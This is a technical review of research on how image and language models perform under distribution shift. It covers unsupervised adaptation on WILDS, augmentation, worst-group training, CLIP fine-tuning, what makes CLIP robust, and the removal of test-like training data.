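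A hospital or a satellite operator may have plenty of images from a new setting but no labels for them. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the WILDS datasets to test whether such data helps. Some of the methods it evaluates match features between labelled and unlabelled data. Others train on the model's own predictions for the unlabelled examples, or pretrain on those examples before fine-tuning on the labelled ones.

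Most of these methods failed to beat standard training, and none clearly beat it on text, molecules, wheat fields or photographs from new cameras. The clear successes were on tumour slides and satellite images, and only with Noisy Student and SwAV. In Noisy Student, a fully trained model labels the new images and a second model learns from these labels. SwAV pretrains a network to give altered versions of the same image similar features.

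On Camelyon17, standard training without augmentation achieved 70.8% accuracy on the new hospital's slides. Adding data augmentation raised this to 82.0%, while Noisy Student reached 86.7% and SwAV 91.4%. SwAV's ID accuracy was only 1.7 points higher than that of standard training with augmentation, so better ID accuracy can't explain most of its 9.4-point gain in OOD accuracy. The augmentation included random colour changes, which resemble the differences between hospitals' stains. Camelyon17 is also the dataset on which models with equal ID accuracy differ most in OOD accuracy, so a technique can make an unusually large difference there.

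The gains on satellite images were smaller. Noisy Student raised accuracy in the worst region from 34.8% to 37.8%, but a model trained with the correct labels for the additional images reached 58.7%. The unlabelled images therefore contain a lot of useful information that these methods fail to extract. Almost all these methods had beaten standard training when trained on photographs and tested on sketches, so success on that popular test was a poor predictor of success on these datasets.

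### Augmentations that help with some natural shifts

Hendrycks and colleagues made the most direct challenge to Taori and colleagues, disputing an early version of their conclusions. They introduced DeepAugment, which passes each training image through a network built to compress or sharpen pictures while randomly disturbing the network's weights and internal signals. This produces a distorted picture of the same object. They trained a ResNet-50 on these pictures and on images altered by AugMix. The table compares this model with others on ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, toys and other renditions.

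| Model | Error on ordinary images of the same classes | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| With adversarial training | 25.1% | 68.6% |
| With pretraining on ten times as many labelled images | 7.0% | 62.8% |
| With AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-152 (a larger network) | 6.8% | 58.7% |

DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error under distribution shift by more than 10 points and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. This is an improvement whether robustness is measured by the error under shift or by the gap between that error and ordinary error. Adversarial training also narrowed the gap, from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but only because ordinary error tripled.

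Taori and colleagues accept the result for DeepAugment. In their analysis of ImageNet-R, DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained model with a modified architecture reached 22.7 points, and was also 5.7 points more accurate on ImageNet-R than the same model without the technique. Models trained on additional data reached up to 29.1 points. Hendrycks and colleagues caution that the Instagram photographs used to train one such model probably included many renditions, in which case its training data already contained images like those in ImageNet-R.

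Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 photographs that were blurry when taken. Every technique that helped with synthetic corruptions helped with these too, so synthetic tests can predict robustness to a natural shift that changes images in a similar way. But ImageNetV2 has no such obvious change, which may be why Taori and colleagues found such a weak relationship there.

The same augmentations did little for other shifts. A ResNet-50 trained to recognise types of business from North American shopfronts had an error of 27.2% on new pictures from the same region and 56.7% on pictures from France. With augmentation, the error in France was between 55.4% and 59.3%. Distorting the texture of American buildings does not teach a model what French ones look like. On photographs of clothes seen from other viewpoints or partly hidden, most OOD gains were no larger than expected from the ID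 gains. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no method they tested helps consistently.

In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) similarly reported that models above the line are very rare and had come from only a few kinds of training: augmentation that imitates the expected test data, pretraining on broader data, and pruning, which removes many of a network's weights. They pruned CIFAR-10 networks by 50% to 95%. ID accuracy still predicted OOD accuracy fairly well on CIFAR-10.1, but under Gaussian noise it predicted poorly, and the effect of pruning depended on the architecture and the pruning method. None of the properties they measured, including ID accuracy, consistently explained which models were robust.

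### Known groups

Worst-group training works much better when its users know in advance which groups a model is likely to fail on. In Waterbirds, for example, each combination of bird and background forms a group, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimise

max over groups g of L_g(f)

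where L_g(f) is the average loss of model f on group g. They found that this alone often achieves little. A large network can classify every training image correctly, so the loss is close to zero in every group and no group needs special attention. The network may still have memorised the 56 difficult images without learning anything that works for new ones.

Stopping training early or using a much stronger penalty on large weights kept the network from fitting all the training data, so training had to balance the groups' losses. The table compares standard training at its usual settings with worst-group training stopped early. The MultiNLI task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and negations such as "never" are the misleading cue.

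| Dataset | Average accuracy, standard | Average accuracy, worst-group | Worst group's accuracy, standard | Worst group's accuracy, worst-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 93.2% | 60.0% | 86.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 94.8% | 91.8% | 41.1% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 81.4% | 65.7% | 77.7% |

The method raised the worst group's accuracy by 12 to 47 points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points. By contrast, no method on DomainBed improved on standard training's overall average by more than one point. The worst-group gains depend on having a group label for each training example and a test set with the same groups in different proportions. The method offers no comparable protection against a misleading cue that nobody has identified.

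In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how far such gains extend, using 20 methods and 12 datasets to train more than 10,000 models. The methods improved accuracy on disadvantaged groups only under certain types of shift, and worst-group accuracy traded off against some other measures of performance. Choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well, which is useful when group labels are unavailable because it requires only class labels.

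Invariance methods can fail even on tests built around spurious features. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that most existing methods did poorly on Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST when unlabelled target data were scarce, and some did worse than standard training. Methods such as DANN match the overall distribution of features, so on Waterbirds they may align the backgrounds instead of the birds. The paper's own method, which trains for a range of plausible target distributions, beat standard training by 38.9 points on Waterbirds and 49.5 on CelebA.

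Such results support the objection by Salaudeen and colleagues that methods can't score higher by avoiding spurious features on benchmarks with accuracy on the line. The objection is a fair defence of IRM and similar methods against criticism based on their DomainBed averages. But it doesn't explain why they failed to help on Camelyon17, where there is no precise line and other techniques made a large difference.

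### The same methods on pretrained models

Since about 2022, most research on these methods has started from models such as CLIP, which makes the methods harder to compare. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the definition behind DomainBed does not address pretrained weights, although the test domain is supposed to be unseen. A model pretrained on web images has probably seen many sketches and cartoons, so a high score on them may owe little to the fine-tuning method.

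Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tried to separate the two. They fine-tuned an open version of CLIP with a range of methods on the five DomainBed datasets that contain real images. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well the pretrained model already matched each test image to its label. CLIP models turn both images and texts into lists of numbers, and the alignment score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

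alignment(I, T) = f_I(I) · f_T(T) / (‖f_I(I)‖ ‖f_T(T)‖)

Here, I is the image, T is a text such as "a photo of a dog", and f_I and f_T are the parts of the model that process images and texts. They removed images with very low scores, many of which had wrong labels, and images with very high scores, which often contained the label as written text. They then divided the rest at a score of 0.21. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "All images" refers to the original datasets.

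| Method | All images | Well-aligned images | Poorly aligned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning (zero-shot) | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| CORAL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 45.8 |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 77.7 | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Fine-tuning that includes the test domain | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

CLIPood, the best single method, beat standard fine-tuning by 12.6 points, so the old finding that nothing beats standard training no longer holds here. But standard fine-tuning made the model 6 points worse than no fine-tuning, and almost half of CLIPood's advantage comes from avoiding this damage. CORAL, which is designed to learn features common to the training domains, still did no better than standard fine-tuning. The successful methods keep the model close to its pretrained state. MIRO does this by keeping the model's internal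 features similar to the original ones, and CLIPood does it partly by averaging the original and fine-tuned weights.

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what the model learned in pretraining and learn few new features that generalise. The alignment score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than whether the pretraining data contained a similar-looking image. However, poorly aligned images are also harder in themselves, often because the object is small, and even fine-tuning on the test domain gave only 75.8% accuracy on them. A fairer measure is how far a method falls below the accuracy reached by fine-tuning on the test domain. For CLIPood, this gap is 6.3 points on well-aligned images and 18.7 on poorly aligned ones.

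Much of this difference comes from Terra Incognita, a dataset of camera-trap photographs. On the poorly aligned photographs in that dataset, CLIPood scores 19.9%, against 83.2% for a model trained on the test location. The conclusion still holds without Terra Incognita, since CLIPood then falls short of the ceiling by 0.4 points on well-aligned images and 7.6 on poorly aligned ones.

Later results differ on how much the methods still add. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that, with the stronger of two CLIP models, its own method averages 79.0% on the same five datasets, compared with 74.3% for standard fine-tuning and 70.3% without fine-tuning. It concludes that specialised techniques remain essential. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) found that a method using information about each image's domain had less of an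 advantage as models grew, and only a marginal one with the largest CLIP and DINOv2 models (DINOv2 learns from images without captions). This comparison used PACS, where a simple classifier on the largest CLIP model's features already averaged 98.6%, which left almost no room for improvement.

How much a technique helps also depends on the pretrained model. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) compared leading methods with a linear probe, which trains only a simple classifier on the pretrained network's features. When the probe was already accurate, the other methods often barely beat it or did worse, and only the paper's own method kept a clear lead on every model tested. Several of the methods had done well mainly on the type of network they were designed for.

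Tests on familiar images may not reveal real differences between methods. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) compared ways of fine-tuning CLIP on targets that differed to varying degrees from its pretraining data, and also used a model from which some knowledge had been deliberately removed. All the methods performed about equally well on the more familiar targets, but a new method did significantly better than the rest on the less familiar ones. This method teaches the model to recognise domains while keeping that information separate from its classification of objects.

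## Controlled training experiments on what makes models robust

CLIP lies far above the line that ordinary ImageNet models follow, but it differs from them in so many ways that comparing finished models cannot show why. To separate the possible causes, researchers trained new models and varied as few of these causes as possible at a time, first with images and later with text.

### How CLIP works

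Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web, each with the text that had accompanied it. One network turns images into lists of numbers, and another does the same for texts. In each training step, the model receives N images and their N captions (N was 32,768 in OpenAI's training runs) and has to work out which caption belongs to which image. If uᵢ is the list for image i and vⱼ the list for caption j, both scaled to length 1, their similarity is

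sᵢⱼ = uᵢ · vⱼ / τ

The dot product is the cosine that Teterwak and colleagues used as their alignment score, and τ is a small number that determines how much a difference in cosine matters. The loss for image i is

−log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) )

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption among all N. A similar loss is used for matching each caption to its image, and training minimises the average of the two losses. This is called a contrastive loss because the model learns to distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones. Nobody needs to sort the images into classes, so the training set can include almost any image that people post with a description.

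To classify a photograph, a user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the sentence most similar to the image. Suppose the cosine similarity with the image is 0.27 for the dog sentence and 0.25 for a cat sentence. With τ = 0.01, the lowest value Radford and colleagues allowed, the probability of "dog" is e²⁷ / (e²⁷ + e²⁵), or 88%. Because a new set of classes requires only new sentences, researchers can test CLIP on ImageNet zero-shot, without training it on any of ImageNet's labelled images.

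### How much of the gap CLIP closed

Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet in the usual way. Both have the same accuracy on ImageNet.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
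| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.2% | 74.5 |

Radford and colleagues calculated that zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and out-of-distribution accuracy by up to 75%. ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch are the easiest test sets to interpret because they use all 1,000 ImageNet classes. CLIP roughly halved the gap on ImageNetV2 and reduced it by 69% on ImageNet-Sketch, from 51.0 percentage points to 16.0.

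The largest differences in the table are harder to interpret. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, which puts a ResNet-101, a deeper version of the same network, at a particular disadvantage. ImageNet-R covers only 200 classes, so a model has fewer wrong answers to choose from. This helps explain how CLIP can score higher on ImageNet-R's paintings and toys than on ImageNet.

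The comparison on ImageNet is also uneven, because only the ResNet-101 learned from ImageNet's own training images. A classifier can learn regularities of a dataset, such as its typical framing, that raise its score only on that dataset. CLIP had no such advantage on ImageNet, so its 76.2% may reflect more general ability than the ResNet-101's 76.2%. Radford and colleagues expected zero-shot models to be more robust for this reason, but they cautioned that their results did not establish the cause. CLIP's large and varied dataset, or its use of natural language, might make a model robust whether or not it was later trained on ImageNet.

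### Five possible causes

Fang and colleagues tested five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, their source, the captions used in training, the sentences used for classification, and the contrastive loss. Radford and colleagues had already found that a CLIP model's architecture and size did not affect its robustness.

#### Captions

Fang and colleagues needed a dataset with both captions and class labels to separate the effect of captions from the effect of images. They built one from ImageNet, much of which came from Flickr. A 2011 ImageNet release lists each image's web address, which they used to retrieve the titles, descriptions and tags that photographers had written. Their dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, more than a third of the usual ImageNet training set. The text contains the correct class name for 94% of the images.

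Fang and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 image networks on these images in two ways, either from the captions with CLIP's contrastive loss or from the class labels with standard supervised training. On most natural shifts, both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

ImageNet-Captions is much smaller than CLIP's training set, and the best model trained on the original captions reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet. Captions might improve robustness only when a model has learned language from much more text. To test this, Fang and colleagues started with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captions, and trained only the image network from scratch. This raised accuracy but did not increase effective robustness.

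They also tried replacing the photographers' text with a plain sentence naming the class. This raised ImageNet accuracy to 50.5%, slightly above the 48.7% of a model trained on labels, but again brought no extra robustness. The wording of the captions therefore greatly affected accuracy, but the models stayed on the line.

#### The source of the images

In their next experiment, Fang and colleagues kept the kind of images on which CLIP becomes robust but removed most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, which contains 14.8 million Flickr photographs with English titles or descriptions. CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M lie above the ImageNet line.

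Fang and colleagues took a network that had learned from these photographs through SimCLR, which uses no text. SimCLR trains a network to give two altered versions of the same photograph similar lists of numbers, and different photographs dissimilar ones. To turn the network into a classifier, they searched each photograph's title and description for the name of an ImageNet class and used the match as the label. They discarded photographs with no match or more than one.

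This crude procedure left 1.7 million photographs, 11% of the collection, in 953 classes that ranged in size from one photograph to 280,351. The classifier still reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the OOD test sets. A CLIP model trained on the whole collection with its captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness.

This is the most informative of Fang and colleagues' experiments because it shows that a model can match CLIP's robustness without CLIP's training method. Language still played a small part, since the labels came from searching the captions for class names. But these labels contain very little of what a full caption might teach a model, so it is unlikely that detailed language made CLIP robust.

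#### Classification sentences, contrastive loss and dataset size

Fang and colleagues ran over a hundred experiments in which they gave the same trained CLIP model different sentences. They varied the class names, used between 1 and 80 sentence templates, and surrounded the class names with random words. Some choices raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect, as in the earlier example of a CIFAR-10 classifier that guesses half the time.

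The contrastive loss did not explain the robustness either. Fang and colleagues examined models pretrained on ImageNet images with several methods of this general type, including SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV. The methods differ considerably, but all the models had little or no effective robustness.

For the effect of dataset size, Fang and colleagues relied on experiments by Taori and colleagues and Miller and colleagues rather than running a new one. Those experiments used random subsets of datasets such as ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so they did not directly show that the number of images is also irrelevant to effective robustness when the images come from the web.

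#### The conclusion and its gap

Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution almost entirely determines CLIP's robustness. In their view, captions help only indirectly, by making it possible to train on varied web images without giving each one a consistent label.

There is strong evidence that the source of the images matters. Fang and colleagues also attribute the robustness to the source being more diverse, but they did not measure diversity. They compared models trained on ImageNet images with models trained on YFCC or on OpenAI's private collection, and these collections differ in many ways. YFCC may cover more subjects and styles, or it may contain more pictures like those in the OOD tests. Later researchers examined the second possibility by removing such pictures.

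YFCC's main advantage could also be that it is not ImageNet. Unlike the models above the line, the models that stayed on it had learned from ImageNet images, so the ID test resembled their training data. Two public training collections are too few to distinguish these explanations.

### Six sources from the web

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues widened the comparison to six data sources, none of which is ImageNet (*Quality Not Quantity*, 2022). They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image network on each source and tested them on four natural distribution shifts.

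| Source | Where the images and texts come from | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | Flickr | 15 million |
| LAION | Web pages in the Common Crawl archive | 15 million |
| Shutterstock | A stock photography website | 15 million |
| Conceptual Captions | Web pages | 12 million |
| RedCaps | 350 selected forums on Reddit | 12 million |
| WIT | Wikipedia | 5 million |

All six sources produced the same line on ImageNetV2, but very different lines on other test sets. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, and models trained on RedCaps had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock clearly led on ImageNet-R. Careful curation did not guarantee robustness, since Wikipedia did not consistently beat minimally filtered sources.

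These results partly fill the gap left by Fang and colleagues. Avoiding ImageNet in training may explain an advantage that all six sources share, but it can't explain why they differ so much on sketches or unusual viewpoints, so something about the content of each source must matter too. The pattern seems plausible given what the sources contain. RedCaps, for example, is mostly photographs, which may help more with ObjectNet than with sketches. Nguyen and colleagues did not test such explanations.

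#### Mixing sources

Nguyen and colleagues found that combining data sources gave a model intermediate robustness rather than the strengths of every source. They trained CLIP on 7.5 million pairs each from YFCC and LAION, keeping the total at 15 million, and the resulting line fell between the lines of the two separate sources. It stayed there when they used all 30 million pairs. When they varied the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Mixtures of more sources behaved similarly, as did ordinary classifiers trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10.

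A mathematical model close to the Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues accounts for this. Every dataset has two classes and a direction θ that separates them. A classifier trained on a dataset ends up near that dataset's direction, with some random error. If θ is the direction of the training data, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the directions of the ID and OOD test data, then in high dimensions

Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ [cos(θ₂, θ) · ρ₂ / (cos(θ₁, θ) · ρ₁)] · Φ⁻¹(acc₁)

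where ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how far apart the classes are in each test set relative to the noise. The number of training examples and the training method change both accuracies by the same factor on the probit scale, so they cancel out of the slope. The slope does depend on the training data, unlike in the model of Miller and colleagues. It is steeper when the training data point in a direction closer to that of the OOD test.

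Mixing two datasets averages their directions. Suppose that the two tests are equally noisy and that dataset A has a cosine of 0.8 with the ID test and 0.4 with the OOD test, which gives a slope of 0.5. Dataset B has cosines of 0.6 and 0.54, for a slope of 0.9. If the datasets are the same size and their direction vectors have the same length, the slope for the mixture is

(0.4 + 0.54) / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.67

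Combining two positive fractions by adding their numerators and adding their denominators always gives a fraction between the two, so in this model a mixture can't be more robust than its better component.

#### Is more data always better?

In these experiments, adding data can reduce effective robustness, but it does not necessarily reduce OOD accuracy, because more data usually also raises ID accuracy. In the example above, a model trained on dataset B with 70% ID accuracy has about 68% OOD accuracy. A model trained on the mixture needs 76% ID accuracy to reach the same OOD accuracy. Adding dataset A therefore improves OOD accuracy if it raises ID accuracy by more than 6 percentage points, and reduces it if the gain is smaller.

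A mixture may also suit someone who doesn't know which shift to expect. Suppose one source gives an effective robustness of 10 points on sketches and 2 on unusual viewpoints, while another gives 2 and 10. A mixture that gives 6 on both is the safest choice because its lowest score is 6 rather than 2, although each source beats it on one test.

Still, the findings count against the simplest idea of diversity, that each additional source makes a model more robust. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing each source separately on several kinds of shift and taking more data from the better ones. This can take a lot of computing, since OpenAI needed 18 days on 592 graphics processors to train a full-size CLIP model. They found that they could predict the line for a mixture with less computing by averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source. The averaged outputs gave accuracies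 on the same line as a single model trained on equal amounts of both.

LAION's creators used an existing CLIP model to score how well each image matched its text, and discarded pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.3. In Nguyen and colleagues' mathematical model, filtering data with a more robust model improves the slope, but not beyond the filtering model's own slope. They did not establish that filtering is why LAION works well, because that would require comparing models trained on LAION with models trained on the unfiltered data.

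Nguyen and colleagues trained their models on at most 30 million pairs, far fewer than CLIP's 400 million, but some evidence suggests that the results apply at larger scale. They cite the OpenCLIP project, which reproduced CLIP with public data and found that models trained on 15 million pairs or fewer followed the same effective robustness trend as OpenAI's models. This finding also supports Fang and colleagues' decision to rule out dataset size, this time with images from the web.

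### The same pattern in language models

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied what determines how a language model's performance on one collection of text relates to its performance on another. They compared over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved at different points in training. They measured loss rather than accuracy. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the correct text. For standard benchmark questions, they counted only the loss on the correct answer.

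The losses followed a shifted power law:

L_y ≈ K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

Here L_x and L_y are the losses of the same model on two datasets. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that a model trained on a given text collection could reach on them, however large the model and however long its training. K and κ are constants fitted to the data. Moving E_y to the left-hand side and taking logarithms gives

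log(L_y − E_y) ≈ log K + κ · log(L_x − E_x)

The relation is therefore a straight line on logarithmic scales once the unavoidable part of each loss is subtracted. Halving the excess loss on one dataset halves it on the other if κ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if κ is 2. The fit was good except for some models early in training, whose losses were still high.

To find out what changes this curve, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained two very different types of model, Llama and Mamba. Llama is a transformer, the standard design for language models, in which each word can use information directly from all earlier words. Mamba is a state-space model, which compresses the earlier text into a running summary. They trained both on FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational value), on C4 (general web pages) and on a version of the Pile (a mixture of sources) with copyrighted material removed.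 The table compares models of about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training. Average text loss is the mean across five general text collections, and average test loss is the mean across five question benchmarks.

| Training data | Model | Average text loss | Average test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
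| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

The Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have almost the same text loss, but their test losses differ by 0.87. Switching from Mamba to Llama changes the test loss by at most 0.16. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest text loss but do much worse on the benchmarks than those trained on FineWeb-Edu.

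About two thirds of the difference in average loss between the Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 comes from one benchmark, MMLU, a set of exam questions. The FineWeb-Edu model has a loss of 2.14 on MMLU, and the C4 model has a loss of 5.04. It seems natural that educational pages help with exams. The C4 model does slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense, so the best source of training data depends on the test, as it did with the image collections.

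Other choices had little effect. Models of different depths and widths stayed on the same curve, as did models trained with different learning rates or with passages of 1,024 to 3,076 tokens. Changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, made a small difference. Some public models deviated from the curves, possibly because they use the same weights to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test this. They also cite a training method that gradually deepens the network and appears to change the relation between losses, so factors other than data may also change it.

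The evidence for language models is less direct than for images. Most of the controlled comparisons use models of about 420 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards, although the analysis also includes larger public models. Language models also lack matched ID and OOD test sets like ImageNet and ImageNetV2. FineWeb-Edu is the reference even for models trained on other text, though Mayilvahanan and colleagues report that choosing another reference does not change their conclusions.

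Lower loss also does not guarantee higher accuracy, because a model may assign more probability to the correct answer and still give a wrong one a higher probability. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, Mamba's loss followed the power law closely while its accuracy never rose above chance.

The results also seem to conflict with those of Saxena and colleagues, who found that language models pretrained on different text fell on the same accuracy line. Those models had all been fine-tuned on the task, whereas Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested theirs without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the same data might reduce the differences that pretraining creates, but neither group tested this explanation.

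### Image encoders in 2025 and 2026

Newer image models trained on text score far higher than CLIP did in 2021. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of Meta models trained on 5.4 billion image and text pairs, and compares it with SigLIP 2, a Google family trained on 10 billion. *IronViT* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the carmaker Xpeng that learned to imitate three existing image models. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in per cent, and its parameter counts cover only the image network.

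| Model | Parameters | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Sketch | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | 0.3 billion | 76.2 | 70.1 | 72.3 | 60.2 | 88.9 | 77.2 |
| SigLIP 2, giant | 1.1 billion | 85.0 | 79.8 | 88.0 | 77.4 | 96.6 | 90.5 |
| Perception Encoder, G | 1.9 billion | 85.4 | 80.2 | 88.2 | 76.5 | 96.5 | 92.6 |
| Perception Encoder, L | 0.3 billion | 83.5 | 77.9 | 84.7 | 73.4 | 95.2 | 89.0 |
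| IronViT-Softmax | about 0.4 billion | 83.3 | 76.9 | – | 71.2 | 94.1 | 82.0 |

The largest Perception Encoder makes 39% fewer errors than CLIP on ImageNet, 34% fewer on ImageNetV2 and 41% fewer on ImageNet-Sketch. The reduction is larger on ObjectNet (57%) and on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R (68% each). The model gets 96.5% of ImageNet-R right, which leaves little room to distinguish the best models on that benchmark.

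Higher accuracy does not necessarily mean higher effective robustness. The plain-scale ImageNetV2 line predicts 64.4% for a model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, so CLIP's effective robustness is 5.7 points. Extended beyond its data, the line predicts about 74.6% for the largest Perception Encoder, which gives it an effective robustness of roughly 5.6 points. On this shift, four years of progress raised accuracy but left effective robustness about the same.

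Models with similar ImageNet accuracy can differ on the other test sets. Huang and colleagues used one protocol to retest the smaller models, including a SigLIP 2 model with about 0.4 billion parameters. The three models below are within 0.6 points of each other on ImageNet and 1.0 on ImageNetV2, but up to 8 points apart on ImageNet-A.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketch | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
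| Perception Encoder, L | 83.6 | 77.9 | 73.5 | 90.2 |
| SigLIP 2, 0.4 billion | 83.8 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 85.6 |
| IronViT-Softmax | 83.3 | 76.9 | 71.2 | 82.0 |

SigLIP 2 leads on sketches and Perception Encoder leads on ImageNet-A. Nguyen and colleagues found similar differences between data sources, but these two models also differ in architecture and training method, so their data may not be the reason.

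Bolya and colleagues offer some evidence that better training techniques can also improve robustness, even when the data stay the same. Using a fixed collection of 2.3 billion pairs and a nearly constant computing budget, they improved an ordinary CLIP model step by step. Five of the changes, including larger batches, a different optimiser and sharper images at the end of training, together raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.1 points and average accuracy across ImageNet and five OOD test sets by 5.0 points.

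Those figures are raw accuracies, however, and accuracy on the harder test sets normally rises faster than accuracy on ImageNet. The L version of Perception Encoder scores 5.1 points higher than the smaller B version on ImageNet and 10.7 points higher on the six-set average, a gain of 2.1 points per ImageNet point. The five training changes raised that average by 2.4 points per ImageNet point. The similar ratios suggest that most of the training changes' benefit under shift came with the general gain in accuracy, as expected from Fang and colleagues' results.

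Changing the training data had a more distinctive effect. Bolya and colleagues continued training an unfinished version of their model on 17 million videos with their original titles and descriptions. ImageNet accuracy went from 83.3% to 83.2%, while ObjectNet accuracy rose from 85.8% to 87.1%. Videos often show an object from several angles, which may be why they helped most on ObjectNet, a test set built around unusual viewpoints.

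## Experiments that remove training data resembling the test

Fang and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to its training data, which leaves two possible explanations. Varied data may teach a model to recognise objects in kinds of image it was not trained on. Or the data may simply include images like those in the tests, since large web collections contain sketches, paintings and photographs from odd angles. A test like ImageNet-Sketch would then be out of distribution for ImageNet models but not for CLIP. To separate these explanations, researchers removed images resembling the tests from the training data and trained CLIP again.

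### Removing the closest matches

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, worked with LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million images and captions from the web. To measure how alike two images are, they used the cosine similarity of a trained CLIP model's lists of numbers for them, which is high when the images resemble each other in both content and style. For a test image t and a training set D, the similarity of the closest training image is

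s(t, D) = max over x in D of cos(x, t)

The similarity between a test sketch and its closest match in LAION predicted CLIP's accuracy well. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches whose closest match had a similarity of 0.38, and 69% of those with a copy in LAION. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had a near duplicate in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had one in ImageNet's training set. However, a sketch with many close matches may also be more typical and therefore easier to classify, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the similar training images caused the higher accuracy.

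The main experiment therefore changed the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues first removed duplicates within LAION, which left about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's own training images with captions such as "a photo of a dog". For each test image t, they then deleted every web image x for which

cos(x, t) > s(t, ImageNet)

If the ImageNet photograph closest to a test sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6 to it, the experiment removes every web image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch. After this is done for every test image, the remaining training data are no closer to any test image than ImageNet is, but they are still more than a hundred times larger than ImageNet.

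Each row of the table describes a CLIP model trained after this procedure removed data resembling one test set. The models had the same small architecture, and the accuracy before removal comes from a model trained on all the data.

| Test set | Images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9% | 69.5% |
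| ImageNetV2 | 0.27 million | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 0.14 million | 23.3% | 23.0% |

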